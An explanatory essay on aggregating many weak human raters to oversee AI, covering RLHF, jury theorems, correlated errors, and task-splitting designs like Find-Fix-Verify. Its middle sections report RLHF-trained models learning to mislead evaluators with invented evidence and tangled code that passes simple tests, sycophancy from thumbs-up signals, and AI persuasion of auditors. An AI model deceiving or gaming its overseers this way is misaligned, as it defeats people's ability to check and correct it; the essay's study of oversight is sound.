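# Aggregating many weak human overseers: what mass online crowd experiments show

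## What it means for a crowd to oversee an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check what the system does and have some way of changing it. For chatbots, crowds do much of the checking. A person reads a short conversation and two possible answers from the chatbot, then marks the better one. A developer gathers thousands of these choices and trains the model to give more answers like the ones people picked. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) timed professional annotators over 4,200 such comparisons, which took just under a minute each on average.

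Harder material takes longer to judge. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) used deliberately difficult questions with two long answers each, and a plain A-or-B choice took 419 seconds. That is about seven minutes, which is still very little time to check a long legal argument or a large program.

A *rater* is anyone whose judgement, vote or command the system counts. A *weak overseer* is a rater with too little time, context or skill to judge the whole task reliably alone. This depends more on the situation than on the person, so a cardiologist with one minute and no patient history is a weak overseer of medical advice.

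*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) illustrates how unreliable a single choice can be, even before different people disagree. Its participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so they knew the context better than any hired rater could. After three days, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better, and 59%, not far above chance, when they had called it only slightly better. The sample is small, and preferences between personalised answers are probably less stable than judgements of, say, arithmetic.

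Because a single choice is so noisy, a crowd oversight channel needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many raters' inputs into one verdict, action or training signal. The simplest is majority vote. Most design decisions in such a channel are about the aggregation rule: whose input counts, how much it counts, and what happens to ties.

Pooling raters is one way to get a strong verdict from weak judges. Research on *scalable oversight*, which studies how weaker judges can supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided, mostly gives the judge help from AI instead. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup as a powerful model that nobody fully trusts and a weaker judge, human or machine, that people do trust. In debate, for example, two copies of the model argue opposite sides and the judge picks a winner. In self-critique,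 the model points out flaws in its own work. A developer can combine this approach with pooling by giving every member of a crowd an AI assistant. Help can also mislead judges, though. In one of the paper's experiments, people who researched a chatbot's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. If most of a crowd is biased in the same direction for the same reason, adding more raters will not remove the bias.

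### How small choices reach the model

The standard way to train a chatbot on a crowd's judgments is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, the developer collects human preferences and uses them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers that score highly.

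The crowd never sees most of the answers it is in effect judging, because the reward model stands in for the raters. The model reproduces their blind spots as well as their good sense. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference data as ground truth, because people make these judgements under time pressure and ambiguity, and a labeller may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident.

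RLHF is now only one of the methods used to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert also describes instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics, which can be done without raters. Human preference is still needed for style and other qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can specify. This is awkward for oversight, because it leaves the crowd with questions that have no known correct answer to check against. Crowds are still in use, however, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which reports how the models were built and tested, has a section on crowd workers.

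Ordinary users can also be raters without signing up for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please, and it thinks the new signal may have contributed. OpenAI also explains that training combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. A crowd's influence therefore depends on how heavily its votes are weighted against the other signals, as well as on the votes themselves.

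### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on comparisons, a developer has to turn "A beat B" into numbers. The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each option i a score s_i and lets the gap between two scores set the chance that people prefer one to the other:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The score gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.1. If they also prefer B to C by 3 to 1, the gap from A to C is twice ln 3, or ln 9, so the model predicts that A will beat C nine times out of ten. The method needs fewer comparisons because nobody has to compare A with C directly. However, it relies on the strong assumption that score gaps add up in this way.

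Public leaderboards use the formula to score whole models. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes in detail. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Its public log for April 2023 to August 2024 contains about 1.8 million of these comparisons.

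A reward model applies the same formula to single answers. A neural network reads the prompt and an answer and outputs a score, and training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices more probable under the formula. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to the answer the rater chose. If the network scored that answer 1.1 higher than the other, P is 0.75 and the penalty is about 0.29; if it scored it 1.1 lower, P is 0.25 and the penalty is about 1.39. Minimizing the total penalty over the dataset moves the scores toward the raters' pooled opinion.

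The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and two excellent answers can look the same as two dreadful ones. The "both are bad" button on Chatbot Arena records some of the missing information, but it is an unsteady measure. Chen and colleagues followed votes on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%, and it rose among the same voters, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. Voters had raised their standards without changing how they ranked the models. Comparisons are therefore the steadier signal, but an overseer can't learn from them whether either answer is acceptable, which is often what one wants to know for safety.

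The assumption of one score per option also fails in places. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it against the Arena log in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B, the larger of two sibling models from Meta, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive contests, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Votes between dated versions of one model were as lopsided as the formula would predict if the score gap were 37% larger. Bakshi and colleagues favour the explanation that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changes the leaderboard order, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. They say they have not shown the same fault in reward models.

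The 3-to-1 split is also ambiguous. It could mean that every rater leans toward A and picks it three times in four, or that three quarters of the raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. The score gap is 1.1 in both cases. More votes will settle the matter in the first case, but in the second the raters will still disagree no matter how many votes are collected.

### Three jobs for a crowd

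Choosing between answers is only one of the jobs a crowd can do, and the others go wrong in different ways.

In *judging separate items*, each rater gives a verdict on an item that stays the same for every rater. RLHF comparisons, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and leaderboard votes all work this way. Each verdict is recorded separately, so the operator can later discard or reweight a careless one, or ask more people to rate the same item.

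In *steering one shared process live*, many people's inputs merge into a single stream of actions, and each action changes the situation everyone faces next. Supervision of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, takes this form if several people can redirect or stop it while it works. The operator cannot collect more opinions about a step the agent has already taken. A sensible command can also arrive too late, which is not a problem for separate items.

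In *building or guarding one shared artifact*, people work on a common object that persists, such as a jointly edited rulebook for an AI system, and any of them may be able to change what another has done. This means people can often repair mistakes, but they can also destroy good work, so someone has to keep watch. Leaderboards partly fit this category, because each vote is a separate judgement but the ranking is one public object that model developers have an obvious interest in influencing.

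### Three crowds that left records

Most evidence about large crowds steering something live or making a shared artifact comes from outside AI. The discussion site Reddit has opened a shared online canvas, r/place, three times, in 2017, 2022 and 2023. In Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 broadcast on the video-streaming site Twitch, the audience jointly controlled the one character in a game of Pokémon Red. In the 2011 Shredder Challenge, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $50,000 to the first team that could answer questions about five sets of shredded documents. A team at the University of California, San Diego, let anyone online join its attempt.

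The r/place figures below come from *Latent Structure in Collaboration* (2018) and Wu and Silva's *How Millions Coordinate at Scale* (2024). The Pokémon game figures come from *The dynamics of collective social behavior in a crowd controlled game* (2019).

| Event | What a participant could do | Size | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/place, 2017 edition | Recolour one pixel on a canvas of 1,000 by 1,000, then wait 5 to 20 minutes | About 1.2 million accounts and 16.6 million placements in 72 hours | Position, colour, time and a scrambled user ID for each placement |
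| Twitch Plays Pokémon | Type a game command such as "up" or "start" into the chat, from which a program fed the game | About a million players over 17 days | Chat commands by user, timed only to the minute in part of the record |
| Shredder Challenge, San Diego team | Move scraps of paper around a shared virtual board | About 3,500 participants over three weeks | Moves of each piece, with user and time |

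Counts of participants in the 2022 edition of r/place differ by a factor of about ten. Wu and Silva count 108 million, whereas Mediaweek's *10.4 million people get involved as r/place returns to Reddit* gives 10.4 million people and more than 160 million placements. The lower count implies about 15 placements per person, close to the 14 of 2017, while the higher one implies between one and two. The lower count is therefore much more believable, and averages per participant based on the higher one are suspect.

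These events are worth an overseer's attention because the participants cared about the outcome. Communities on r/place wanted their pictures to survive, Pokémon players wanted to finish the game, and the puzzle solvers stood to share a prize. They also faced real opponents: rival groups painted over each other's work, and a competing team attacked the San Diego board. A laboratory study would usually have to script such sabotage. The logs cover ordinary participants as well as memorable ones, so researchers can count the people who did very little.

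The analogy between these crowd experiments and AI oversight is weak in several ways. People mostly took part in the experiments for fun. Paid annotators work under instructions, and their employer can train or dismiss them, so mischief in a game is weak evidence of how much to expect in a labelling team. An open channel such as a public leaderboard is closer to the game. r/place also had no correct answer, and a picture's survival showed only that it had defenders, so r/place can inform questions about coordination and control but not about accuracy. The shredded documents did have a correct answer, and the Pokémon game had a clear goal.

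Participants could also see what their actions did. A pixel changed colour, two scraps of paper fitted or did not, and the character in the Pokémon game moved, though with a lag of 20 to 30 seconds. Most AI raters get no such feedback. Even Chatbot Arena voters learn only the models' names, not whether the answer they chose was right. A crowd that fixes mistakes it can see is therefore poor evidence that raters who get no feedback would fix theirs. The lack of feedback does help the operator, since raters who cannot see one another's votes cannot copy them, and a saboteur cannot easily tell whether the sabotage worked. People supervising an agent live do see what happens next, so their situation is fairly close to that of the Pokémon players.

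The most common job in AI feedback is judging separate items. None of the three crowds did this, so evidence about it has to come from studies of raters. RLHF also moves a model toward whatever its raters approve of, including any mistake they make reliably. The crowds working on the canvas, the shredded document and the video game did not face a system that adapted to their judgments this way.

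## Working out whether more raters will improve the verdict

An operator who distrusts a crowd's verdict can usually pay for more raters. Whether they help depends on how often each rater is right and how often raters are wrong about the same items. This is worth calculating before spending money, because a larger crowd is sometimes more likely to be wrong than a single rater.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

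In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His theorem covers a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern form, which assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, with p greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't help predict another's. If both assumptions hold, the probability of a correct majority rises toward 1 as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties).

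Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, already better than any of its members. For n raters, the sum covers every way for more than half of them to be right:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), over all k greater than n/2

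Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. The majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 raters and about 98% of the time with 101.

By the same calculation, adding raters makes the verdict worse when each rater does slightly worse than a coin toss. At 45% each, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, so the operator would do far better to ask one person. As the crowd grows, the share of correct votes settles close to p, so whether the majority is right depends on whether p is above or below one half. The vote count doesn't reveal which it is, because a split of 55 to 45 looks the same whether the 55 are right or wrong.

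The theorem also applies only when a question has a correct answer, as "Does this program work?" does. There is probably no correct answer to "Which of these two poems is nicer?", so adding raters will only give a more precise measure of the crowd's taste.

### When raters make the same mistakes

Independence is hard to get, and secret voting doesn't guarantee it. Raters who never meet can still make the same mistakes because they read the same text or share a misconception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls these influences common causes. Participants who can watch one another, as the players in Twitch Plays Pokémon could, may also copy each other's mistakes.

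Statisticians measure the damage with the correlation ρ between two raters' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two raters always err on the same items. Suppose each rater's error has variance v. The average of n independent errors has variance v/n, but if every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is larger:

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

To find how many independent raters would give an equally precise average, set this equal to v/m and solve for m. The answer is the *effective number of raters*:

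m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 raters and a correlation of 0.1, m is 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Raters | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 101 | 33.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 47.7 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 50 | 10 | 2.5 |

In decision analysis, Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) had already derived bounds of this kind for sources whose errors are related.

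A correlation of 0.1 between raters' errors makes a large crowd much less accurate, but it is easy to overlook when comparing only two raters. If each rater is wrong 40% of the time, two independent raters will both be wrong on 16% of items, and a correlation of 0.1 raises that to 18.4%. With 1,000 raters of the same accuracy and correlation, the majority is correct only about 74% of the time if the difficulty of the items varies smoothly (following a beta distribution, a common modelling choice), which is no better than eleven independent raters would do.

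In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models judge whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72% of items, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

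People did better on this measure. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 and a ceiling of 6 to 12 independent raters. These figures probably overstate how independent the people were, because Kohli took the majority label of the same 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct.

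The effective number describes the precision of the crowd's average, not the accuracy of its majority vote. Two hypothetical batches of tasks show the difference. In the first, raters are right 90% of the time on half of the items and 30% of the time on the rest. In the second, they are right 75% of the time on four fifths of the items and always wrong on the remaining fifth. In both batches, the average rater scores 60% and the error correlation is 0.375, so the effective number can't exceed 2.7, however large the crowd. But the majority vote of a huge crowd would be right on 80% of the items in the second batch and only 50% in the first, where a single rater would do better.

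*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar mismatch among AI judges choosing the better of two answers. Three leading models from different companies were worth 1.4 independent judges, and their majority was right 93% of the time. Ten judges built from smaller open models were worth 3.8 independent judges, but their majority was right 60% of the time, counting ties as errors. An operator should therefore use the effective number to decide whether more of the same raters would add information, and measure accuracy separately.

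### Where lay crowds have matched experts

In an influential early test in 2008, Snow, O'Connor, Jurafsky and Ng paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to do five language-labeling tasks, such as rating the emotion in a headline or picking the sense of an ambiguous word. The workers' pooled labels agreed closely with existing expert labels on all five tasks. For emotion, it took an average of about four non-expert labels per item to match the quality of an expert's.

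Fact-checking looks harder, since professionals research each story. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans judged articles from only the headline and lead sentence. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. MIT News reported a cost of about $0.90 per story.

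Political balance probably matters here because partisans tend to err in opposite directions, so some of their mistakes cancel. The crowd matched a group of experts who often disagreed with each other, which is a lower standard than being right. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023), a later review, is similarly favourable to lay crowds, but three of its four authors also wrote the 2021 paper, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

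Crowds help much less when the evidence is hard for anyone to see. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared two ways of organising people to mark objects in remote-sensing images, such as satellite photographs. A majority vote among several people working independently produced fewer false marks than a chain of reviewers checking one person's work, but it missed just as many real objects. The whole group probably missed objects that were in shadow or had little contrast with their surroundings.

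The crowds did well on tasks where the material was short and ordinary knowledge helped a lot. Rating the tone of a chatbot's reply or spotting an obviously dubious claim seems more like those tasks than finding a subtle flaw in a long program or a medical argument does.

### Why errors are shared in AI oversight

People who lack the expertise to check an answer tend to rely on the same cues. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers because the answers are assertive, flattering or long. An answer with those qualities can therefore fool most of a crowd.

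The answer being rated is also a common cause, because every rater sees the same one. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind has blown to a crime scene. All the jurors see the same hair, so adding jurors doesn't add evidence. The paper proves that if each juror is better than chance at interpreting the shared evidence, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. So if an AI system's answers would mislead even an ideal reader on 20% of items, the majority's accuracy will top out at 80%, however many raters are added.

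#### The pull of the system's own answer

The experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that seeing the same answer can strongly influence people to agree with one another. In the online-research study mentioned earlier, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to do research. They answered 73% to 74% of questions correctly, depending on the group.

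Ten other people did the research without any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that saw the AI's answer. Two of the ten outscored all 106 assisted participants.

The narrow spread of scores is what one would expect if most of the assisted participants ended up agreeing with GPT-4, but it doesn't prove that they erred on the same questions, and ten people is a tiny sample. If every rater defers to the system under review, ρ is 1 and a thousand raters are no more informative than one, because they all repeat the system's own opinion.

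#### Persuasion by the system under review

Training can make the problem worse. Wen and colleagues used RLHF on two language models, both small even for 2024, and tested how well people could judge the results. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

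Human approval rose after training, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On the passages, with a reward model built for that task, it rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. If every passage item were equally hard and the evaluators erred independently, a majority vote of 101 evaluators would have been right more than 90% of the time before training and about 4% afterwards. Real items vary in difficulty, so the actual drop would be smaller, but adding evaluators would still have been the wrong way to fix the problem.

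The evaluators' comments and test results help explain the change. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the resulting models misled people far less often.

AI systems have since become much more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or people tried to change someone's mind or win a donation. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared and stood to earn bonuses, moved political attitudes by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

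The breakdown by audience matters more for crowd design than the average. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their audience in 14 ways, giving 49 subgroups, and the AI had a statistically significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of them. Knowing more about the issue reduced that advantage only from 7.0 to 5.4 points. So the views of a demographically varied crowd may still shift in the same direction when the same system is persuading all of its members.

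The figures concern political opinions and an AI instructed to persuade, so they don't show how often a model could talk an auditor out of a correct verdict, but Hackenburg and colleagues name the persuasion of human auditors as a risk. When they limited the AI to messages about as short and slow as a debater's, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting how much a system can write in its own defence might therefore protect raters, although the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

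### How much independence an operator can restore

Optimists about crowds point out that the operator has some control over the correlation ρ. Cutting it from 0.4 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 2.5 effective raters to 10, which recruiting more raters could not do at ρ = 0.4. To lower ρ, they usually suggest more diverse raters, independent first answers, or help from AI.

Diversity helps when raters make mistakes for different reasons, and belonging to different groups may not be enough to ensure that. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues had more success mixing leading models with smaller open ones. The error correlation was about 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. Adding five small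 models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% that three of the leading models reached by themselves. By analogy, a human crowd might gain more from mixing professions than from mixing people who differ only in age or region, but that needs testing for the task at hand.

Asking raters to answer before they see anyone else's answer is easy, and it reduced false marks on the remote-sensing images. But it has a drawback when raters know little. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people guessed the answers to hard two-choice questions before consulting a chatbot, and 55% of their guesses were right. After the conversation, 71% of their answers were right, compared with 75% for the chatbot alone.

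The majority of 101 independent first guesses, each with a 55% chance of being right, would be correct about 84% of the time, which is better than the chatbot. With an error correlation of 0.1, again spread smoothly over the items, that falls to about 62%. The operator therefore has to measure the correlation to decide whether to protect the raters' independence or show them the AI's answer. Recording a verdict both before and after raters see the AI's answer avoids having to choose in advance. This isn't always possible, since a rater can't judge a program before seeing it, but the operator can still hold back the system's defence of the program and the other raters' votes.

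AI assistance has a mixed record on these questions. Recchia and colleagues showed some participants the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, a simpler setup similar to debate. Those participants did better on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but this came from an exploratory analysis, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In the study with freelancers, AI-written research suggestions didn't help overall. Giving every rater the same assistant also gives their errors a new common cause, because if the assistant misses a flaw, the whole crowd may miss it.

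### Running a pilot before buying more raters

An inexpensive pilot can settle much of this question. The operator collects items whose answers experts have already established, preferably outputs of realistic difficulty from the system the crowd will oversee. Several raters judge each item without seeing one another's verdicts, under the time limit and instructions they would have in real work. In Kohli's data, the effective number stabilized after around 200 items.

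The average error rate, q, is the share of verdicts that are wrong. To estimate the correlation, the operator looks at every pair of raters who judged the same item and counts the share of pairs, b, in which both were wrong. Then:

ρ = (b − q²) / (q(1 − q))

If q is 0.4 and b is 0.184, ρ is 0.1. This version treats raters as interchangeable, which suits a large anonymous crowd. For a small fixed panel, it is better to calculate the correlation for each pair of raters and average them, as Kohli did.

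The number of raters per item strongly affects how precisely a correlation can be estimated. By a standard approximation, 200 items with two raters each would estimate a correlation of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.07, which makes the estimate nearly useless. Using five raters per item reduces the standard error to about 0.03 but requires 1,000 judgements.

With 11 raters per item and a correlation of 0.1, the crowd is equivalent to 5.5 independent raters. Using 101 raters would cost nine times as much and raise that to only 9.2. To check whether accuracy is still improving, the operator can draw random groups of three, five, seven and so on from the pilot data and score their majority verdicts. Testing larger groups requires a pilot with more raters per item. If accuracy has stopped rising with group size, adding more raters of the same kind would waste money.

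Reading the items that most raters got wrong also helps, because a larger crowd will usually get those wrong more reliably. Those items may need specialists, more time or a different way of presenting the answer. Giving more weight to the more accurate raters is another option, but it can't do much about mistakes that nearly everyone makes. In Kohli's tests, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

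Correlated errors can also mislead an operator who is comparing two systems. Ten raters judging 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but the safer sample size is 100, the number of items. Hossain and colleagues compared the two approaches using AI judges on repeated samples of 100 items. In up to 28% of the samples, counting votes gave a statistically significant winner while counting items did not.

A good pilot result can become outdated if the crowd's feedback is used to train the model. In Wen and colleagues' passage task, evaluators did better than chance on the original model and worse than chance on the trained one, even though they used their full three minutes both times. An operator should repeat the pilot on fresh outputs after each round of training, and trust its result less for questions harder than the ones experts could settle.

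## Dividing a judgement into pieces a newcomer can handle

Raters who can't judge a whole task in the time they have may still be able to judge part of it. If every rater sees the whole problem, each verdict covers everything, but raters need a lot of time and whatever background the problem requires. The alternative is to split the problem into pieces that take minutes and need no background, then combine the answers. Shredded documents split well because the San Diego crowd could see whether two scraps fitted together without reading the rest of the page. It is much less obvious that a legal argument or a large program would split well.

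### Find-Fix-Verify

In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) described an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for proofreading or shortening. Their rule of thumb was that about 30% of workers' output on open-ended tasks like these was poor. Some workers did as little as they could. One added a single character to a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, and one replaced the word "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row.

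Their remedy was to give different people different parts of the job:

1. **Find.** About ten workers read a paragraph and mark passages that need attention. The program keeps any passage that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each revise a marked passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only that passage.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the revisions, either choosing the best or flagging the bad ones.

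Finding and fixing errors are separate tasks because a lazy worker who did both would fix the easiest error and stop. Separating them also makes it possible for the program to match revisions that address the same problem, so voters can compare them. Restricting the editable text keeps overeager workers from changing too much. The Verify step uses new workers because people might otherwise vote for their own revisions.

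Bernstein and colleagues tried the proofreader on five texts in which they had counted 49 errors. The crowd found 33, while Word's checker found 15. The crowd fixed 29 of those 33, even though 45% of the corrections workers proposed were ungrammatical. People seemed better at recognising a good correction than at writing one.

The filter was weaker on shortened text. Workers proposed 126 cuts and rewrites, of which 37 were ungrammatical. Verify removed 19 of those, along with 15 good ones, so the ungrammatical share fell only from 29% to 20%. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. The work itself took about two minutes, counting one worker per stage, but the wait for workers to accept the tasks was typically 18 minutes. A commentary printed with the 2015 reprint of *Soylent* reported that recruiting workers by then took seconds rather than minutes.

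An operator could adapt this to AI answers by asking some raters to mark doubtful passages, others to explain what is wrong with each, and new raters to vote on whether the objection holds. Most of the difficulty would probably be in the first stage, Find. In the proofreading test, 16 of the 20 unfixed errors never got past that stage.

The 20% rule makes this worse for subtle flaws. If each of ten raters independently has a 30% chance of noticing a flaw, it will get the two marks required 85% of the time. If the chance is 5%, it will get them only 9% of the time. Forwarding every passage that even one rater marks would raise that 9% to 40%, but it would also send many more false alarms to the later stages. For safety work that is probably a good trade, since those stages are designed to filter out false alarms.

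### Ten minutes each on a hard problem

Soylent's workers could see the paragraph around their piece. *Factored cognition* is a more ambitious approach in which people solve a complex problem by breaking it into parts that each make sense to someone who knows nothing about the whole. The research group Ought (2018) built a web app called Relay to explore this. Relay strictly limited each person's time but let people organise the work as they liked.

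*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require some code. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The programmers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four.

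One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay took an average of 72 minutes per problem, about as long as solo work would have taken, and finished a tenth of the problems. The comparison is rough because some chains were much longer than others and many stopped early. Goldhaber and Evans did not test solo work rigorously, and they think players might improve with practice.

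Players spent much of their time catching up. One said that reading a ten-page document of earlier attempts could take the whole turn. That player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the full problem. A one-line bug survived to the end of the longest chain, which had 41 people. The line set one digit's entry to "False" when it should have been "True", an error that is easy to fix but hard to spot without knowing what the rest of the program is for.

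### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought also tested whether people could *check* finished reasoning in pieces, which is closer to oversight. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes. A second expert added quotes as counterevidence.

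Each judge saw only one step. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotes, while others estimated how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full two-level argument, the system was correct about 69% of the time. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. A simpler version, with quotes attached directly to the main claim, scored 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real. So the experiment supports showing people evidence, but it doesn't show that a second level of splitting helped.

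Even the 69% is generous, because Ought chose the passing thresholds after seeing the data, and other reasonable thresholds gave 55% or 59%. The best setting relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step. This worked because judges were too trusting. Their average ratings were above 50% on most steps, including steps that supported false claims.

Under a more lenient setting, nine false claims got through. In eight of those cases, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing. For example, one claim said a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the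 rules allowed only quotes, and a quote can't show that something is absent. An operator who copies this design should let critics explain their objections in their own words.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

Another way to divide a judgement is by field of knowledge. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but can still rule out a heart condition. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, worked out how to measure an AI system's accuracy from answers like this.

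The method needs multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the operator picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that person's field. If the specialist says yes, the operator knows the correct answer; otherwise, the operator rules out that option and checks whether the system had chosen it.

Suppose there are K options and the system's unknown accuracy is A. When the system is right, it cannot have chosen the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and because the operator picked the specialist at random, each of these is equally likely to be the one ruled out. The share of questions on which the system chose the ruled-out option, c, should therefore be:

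c = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging this gives the accuracy:

A = 1 − (K − 1)c

For example, suppose people rule out one wrong option on each of 300 four-option questions, without needing to know the correct answer. If the system chose the ruled-out option on 30 of them, c is 0.1 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%.

These labels carry less information than ordinary ones, so the operator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A of them to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about 3.9 in this example. The number rises steeply with more options and a weaker system, reaching 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

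Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing benchmarks. With 300 "not this one" labels per run, it estimated a small OpenAI model's accuracy on medical exam questions at 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured with the full answer key. On a broader set of exam questions, it estimated 77.0%, compared with 78.0% from the full answer key. It did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, where the estimate was 10.8% with a standard deviation of about 16 points.

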